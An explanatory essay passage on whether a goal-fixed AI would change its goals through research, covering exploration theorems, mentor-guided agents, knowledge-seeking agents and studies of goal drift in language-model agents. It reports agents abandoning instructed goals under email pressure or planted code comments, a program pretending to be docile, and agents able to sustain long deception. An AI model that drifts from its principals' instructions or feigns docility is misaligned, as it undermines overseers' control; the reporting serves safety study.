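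An agent guaranteed to do well in every computable world has to try every action infinitely often. Suppose it tries an action ten times and then gives it up for good. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in that world the eleventh try brings perfect rewards forever. Giving up would break the guarantee there, so the agent has to try again. The same reasoning applies after eleven tries, or a million. If an action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving is at most about 37% after 100 tries and about 0.004% after 1,000.

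One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An agent with the guarantee would have to test the idea by jumping, even if it also thought flying was unlikely.

AIXI avoids this outcome because it has no such guarantee and may stop exploring altogether. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that chooses between two levers. The first always gives half a point. The second gives nothing until some unknown step and a full point at every step after that, but there is a 50% chance that it will never give anything. The agent discounts rewards by 10% per step. The first lever is worth 0.5 on a scale where a point at every step is worth 1.

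At the start there is a 25% chance that the second lever already pays. Trying it once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it tries the second lever again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the lever will never pay has risen to 102 in 103, or about 99%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent sticks to the safe lever from then on and never finds out if the second lever starts paying at step 150.

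A defender of the argument from science could say that a fixed-goal AI must either explore until something destroys it or miss some discoveries. Curious scientists face the same choice, and those who survive also leave some things untried. Cohen and colleagues think AIXI's behaviour is reasonable given their result. A paperclip maximizer that reasoned the same way could study its odd crystals for centuries and still refuse an experiment that might destroy all its computers.

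The AI could let expendable copies take the risks, which would help against accidents that affect only one machine. The theorem still applies to the whole group, because the event in question can be the loss of every copy. But the theorem doesn't cover changes of goal, because it assumes the agent follows one fixed rule for choosing actions throughout.

Cohen and colleagues propose a safer agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let a mentor, who could be a person, choose the next action. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero. Because Mentee would try only what its mentor would try, its experiments under a human mentor would look like a person's even if its goal was to make paperclips.

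### Agents whose only goal is knowledge

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau designed knowledge-seeking agents, which explore because their only goal is to gain knowledge. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that these agents need no outside reward. Each one acts to maximize a fixed measure of how much it has learned.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes three agents with different measures of utility. The Kullback-Leibler agent values how much new evidence changes its beliefs about which world it is in. The Shannon and Square agents value observations they had thought improbable. If ξ is the probability an agent gave to everything it has observed, the Shannon agent's utility is −log ξ and the Square agent's is −ξ. With base-2 logarithms, a history with a probability of one in eight is worth 3 to the Shannon agent, and a history with a probability of one half is worth 1.

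In a world without chance, improbable observations are informative, so all three agents seek knowledge. With a fair coin, the Shannon agent gains 1 from every toss and could keep tossing forever, much as the curious program kept watching its television. The Kullback-Leibler agent already knows that the coin is fair, so it learns nothing from another toss.

An agent can also run out of things to learn. If a Kullback-Leibler agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories, identifying the true one takes 10 bits of information, so the agent can expect to gain no more than that over its whole life. BayesExp, one of the agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss, chooses its experiments as a Kullback-Leibler agent does but also seeks rewards, so it explores less and less often as it learns.

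Orseau's agents show that an AI can inquire endlessly with a fixed goal, because inquiry is the goal. Unlike the theorem's agents, they also have a reason to avoid being destroyed, since a destroyed agent learns nothing more. But such an agent has no reason to care about people except as sources of information, and once it could predict them, it would have no reason to keep them.

### Behaviour that drifts during long work

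Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by repeatedly calling a language model, sometimes depart from their instructions as they work. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) called this goal drift and measured it in a simulated investment firm. An agent managed the firm's portfolio, and its opening instructions gave it one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then came under pressure from emails and news reports to pursue the opposite goal, maximizing profit, but was never ordered to change.

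The drift score measures how much pressure reduces the share of its budget that the agent puts into stocks that suit its goal. An agent that invests 80% in such stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested four models over 30 rounds of trading, with 20 runs each. When the goal was to lower emissions and the pressure was towards profit, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. When the goal was profit and the pressure was towards lower emissions, they ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Reminding the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced the drift substantially in every case.

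Another of their experiments is closer to research, where a scientist may spend years on a means to an end. The agent had to pursue profit first, as a step towards cutting emissions later, and then notice when to switch. Drift grew as the profit phase got longer. GPT-4o mini drifted a good deal after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held its goal almost perfectly even after 64 rounds, which fill more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. When agents drifted, they more often kept old stocks they should have sold than bought new ones of the wrong kind.

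Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length, so the length of the work was not the main cause. When they replaced only the agent's own messages with random strings, the agents drifted more as the number of such messages grew. They concluded that the agents were mostly copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

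Newer models resist the pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same simulation with eight models. Apart from minor fluctuations, only GPT-4o mini drifted under pressure over 30 rounds. They then had each of the other models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted its behaviour and took it further. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when it reasoned before answering, usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across these experiments.

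An agent whose goal has drifted can leave a history that misleads an agent whose goal has not. This would matter for a maximizer with many copies that read one another's notes. In one experiment, models that took over from drifted agents invested new money according to the right goal but kept the stocks those agents had bought. A research group has a similar problem when a new director plans sensible projects but never closes the old ones.

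It is doubtful whether any of this changed the agents' final goals. The agents received their goals as instructions, and a model can follow an instruction without wanting the result for its own sake. Running a model doesn't alter it, so a new session without the old history starts afresh. Arike and colleagues make no claims about the agents' inner states. They asked the agents to state their goals at the end, and the agents that had drifted most usually stated the wrong one. But a model can infer a plausible goal from the record of what it has just done.

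Some drift may instead reveal values the model already had from training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents a rule and 12 tasks, then placed comments in the code that argued against the rule. When the rule favoured speed over security and the comments urged security, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments urged speed, it hardly drifted. Claude Haiku 4.5 likewise abandoned a rule against privacy much more readily than one in favour of it. Grok Code Fast 1 did the reverse, giving up privacy for better data.

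Arike and colleagues had similarly found that their messages worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, qualities that companies train into their models. In such cases the model follows a preference from earlier training instead of the instruction. GPT-5 mini's result is closer to human values in one sense, since most people value security, but that is because people trained the model to value it. The programming tasks were small, and the rules were somewhat contrived to make violations easy to count.

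Other breakdowns don't involve goals. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports on a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made money in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. The meltdowns were not clearly linked to the agent's memory filling up. The survey also lists compaction, in which a system summarizes a long history to save space, as a cause of drift.

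*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that goal drift is hard to catch because it builds up from steps that each look plausible. Kirgis and colleagues set an agent to build a detector, and it drifted in this way until it was arguing that no detector could exist. For an AI doing science, such drift looks more like a fault than like growing wisdom. GPT-5.1 also held its goals better than GPT-4o mini, which gives no support to the idea that more capable inquirers hold their goals less firmly, though none of the simulations required a discovery. Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that can hold a goal over a long period could also carry out a long deception.

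### Control, creativity and human values

The routes so far concern a single agent. A maximizer might instead look for ideas by running an open-ended search that kept producing new research programs, and those programs could acquire goals of their own. Ecoffet and colleagues think creativity and control are in basic tension in any such search, because its designer sets only the incentives and environment, much as a regulator does for an economy. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that an open-ended system's objectives can keep evolving, so guidance that worked early on may stop working.

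Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may share. Ecoffet and colleagues suspect that the second society would progress much more slowly, but that the first might also publish new ways of making weapons. A maximizer would face the same choice. If it controlled its research programs tightly, it might miss discoveries, and if it gave them freedom, some might turn against it.

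Examples from biology suggest that the outcome depends on the stage at which control is applied. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations by choosing which ones reproduced. But cane toads released in Australia to solve one problem damaged the ecology without solving it. The maximizer might therefore let its programs vary freely in isolation and keep only the docile ones, provided it could distinguish them from programs pretending to be docile.

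Ecoffet and colleagues also see something hopeful in the fact that a search can produce agents that pursue something other than what it selected for. People have used reason, which evolved because it helped them survive, to question their inborn desires and to pursue justice, love and knowledge instead of having as many children as possible. They think nearly everything of moral worth comes from this, and that it may even be desirable for artificial agents to go beyond the incentives that produced them. They still accept that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is probably possible.

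But people question one desire by appealing to other desires. Someone who decides to have fewer children may want time for friends or for music, and evolution supplied those wants too. A paperclip maximizer has no other desire it could use to question its first. An AI produced by open-ended search might have dozens of drives and reflect on them as people do, but those drives would have suited its own simulated surroundings. Ecoffet and colleagues note that search might be more likely to produce agents that agree with us about morality if moral claims are objectively true, which philosophers still dispute.

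Two of the mechanisms push an AI towards human goals or conduct, and in both, people supply the direction. Language models drift towards security and privacy because people trained them to value these things, and Mentee explores as a person would because a person chooses its experiments. When training makes exploration an end in itself, the AI shares one human value but may have none of the others. When a goal is translated or shifts under pressure, the AI becomes harder to predict but no kinder. People who hoped that research would make a paperclip maximizer more humane would be relying on a change of goal whose direction they could not foresee.
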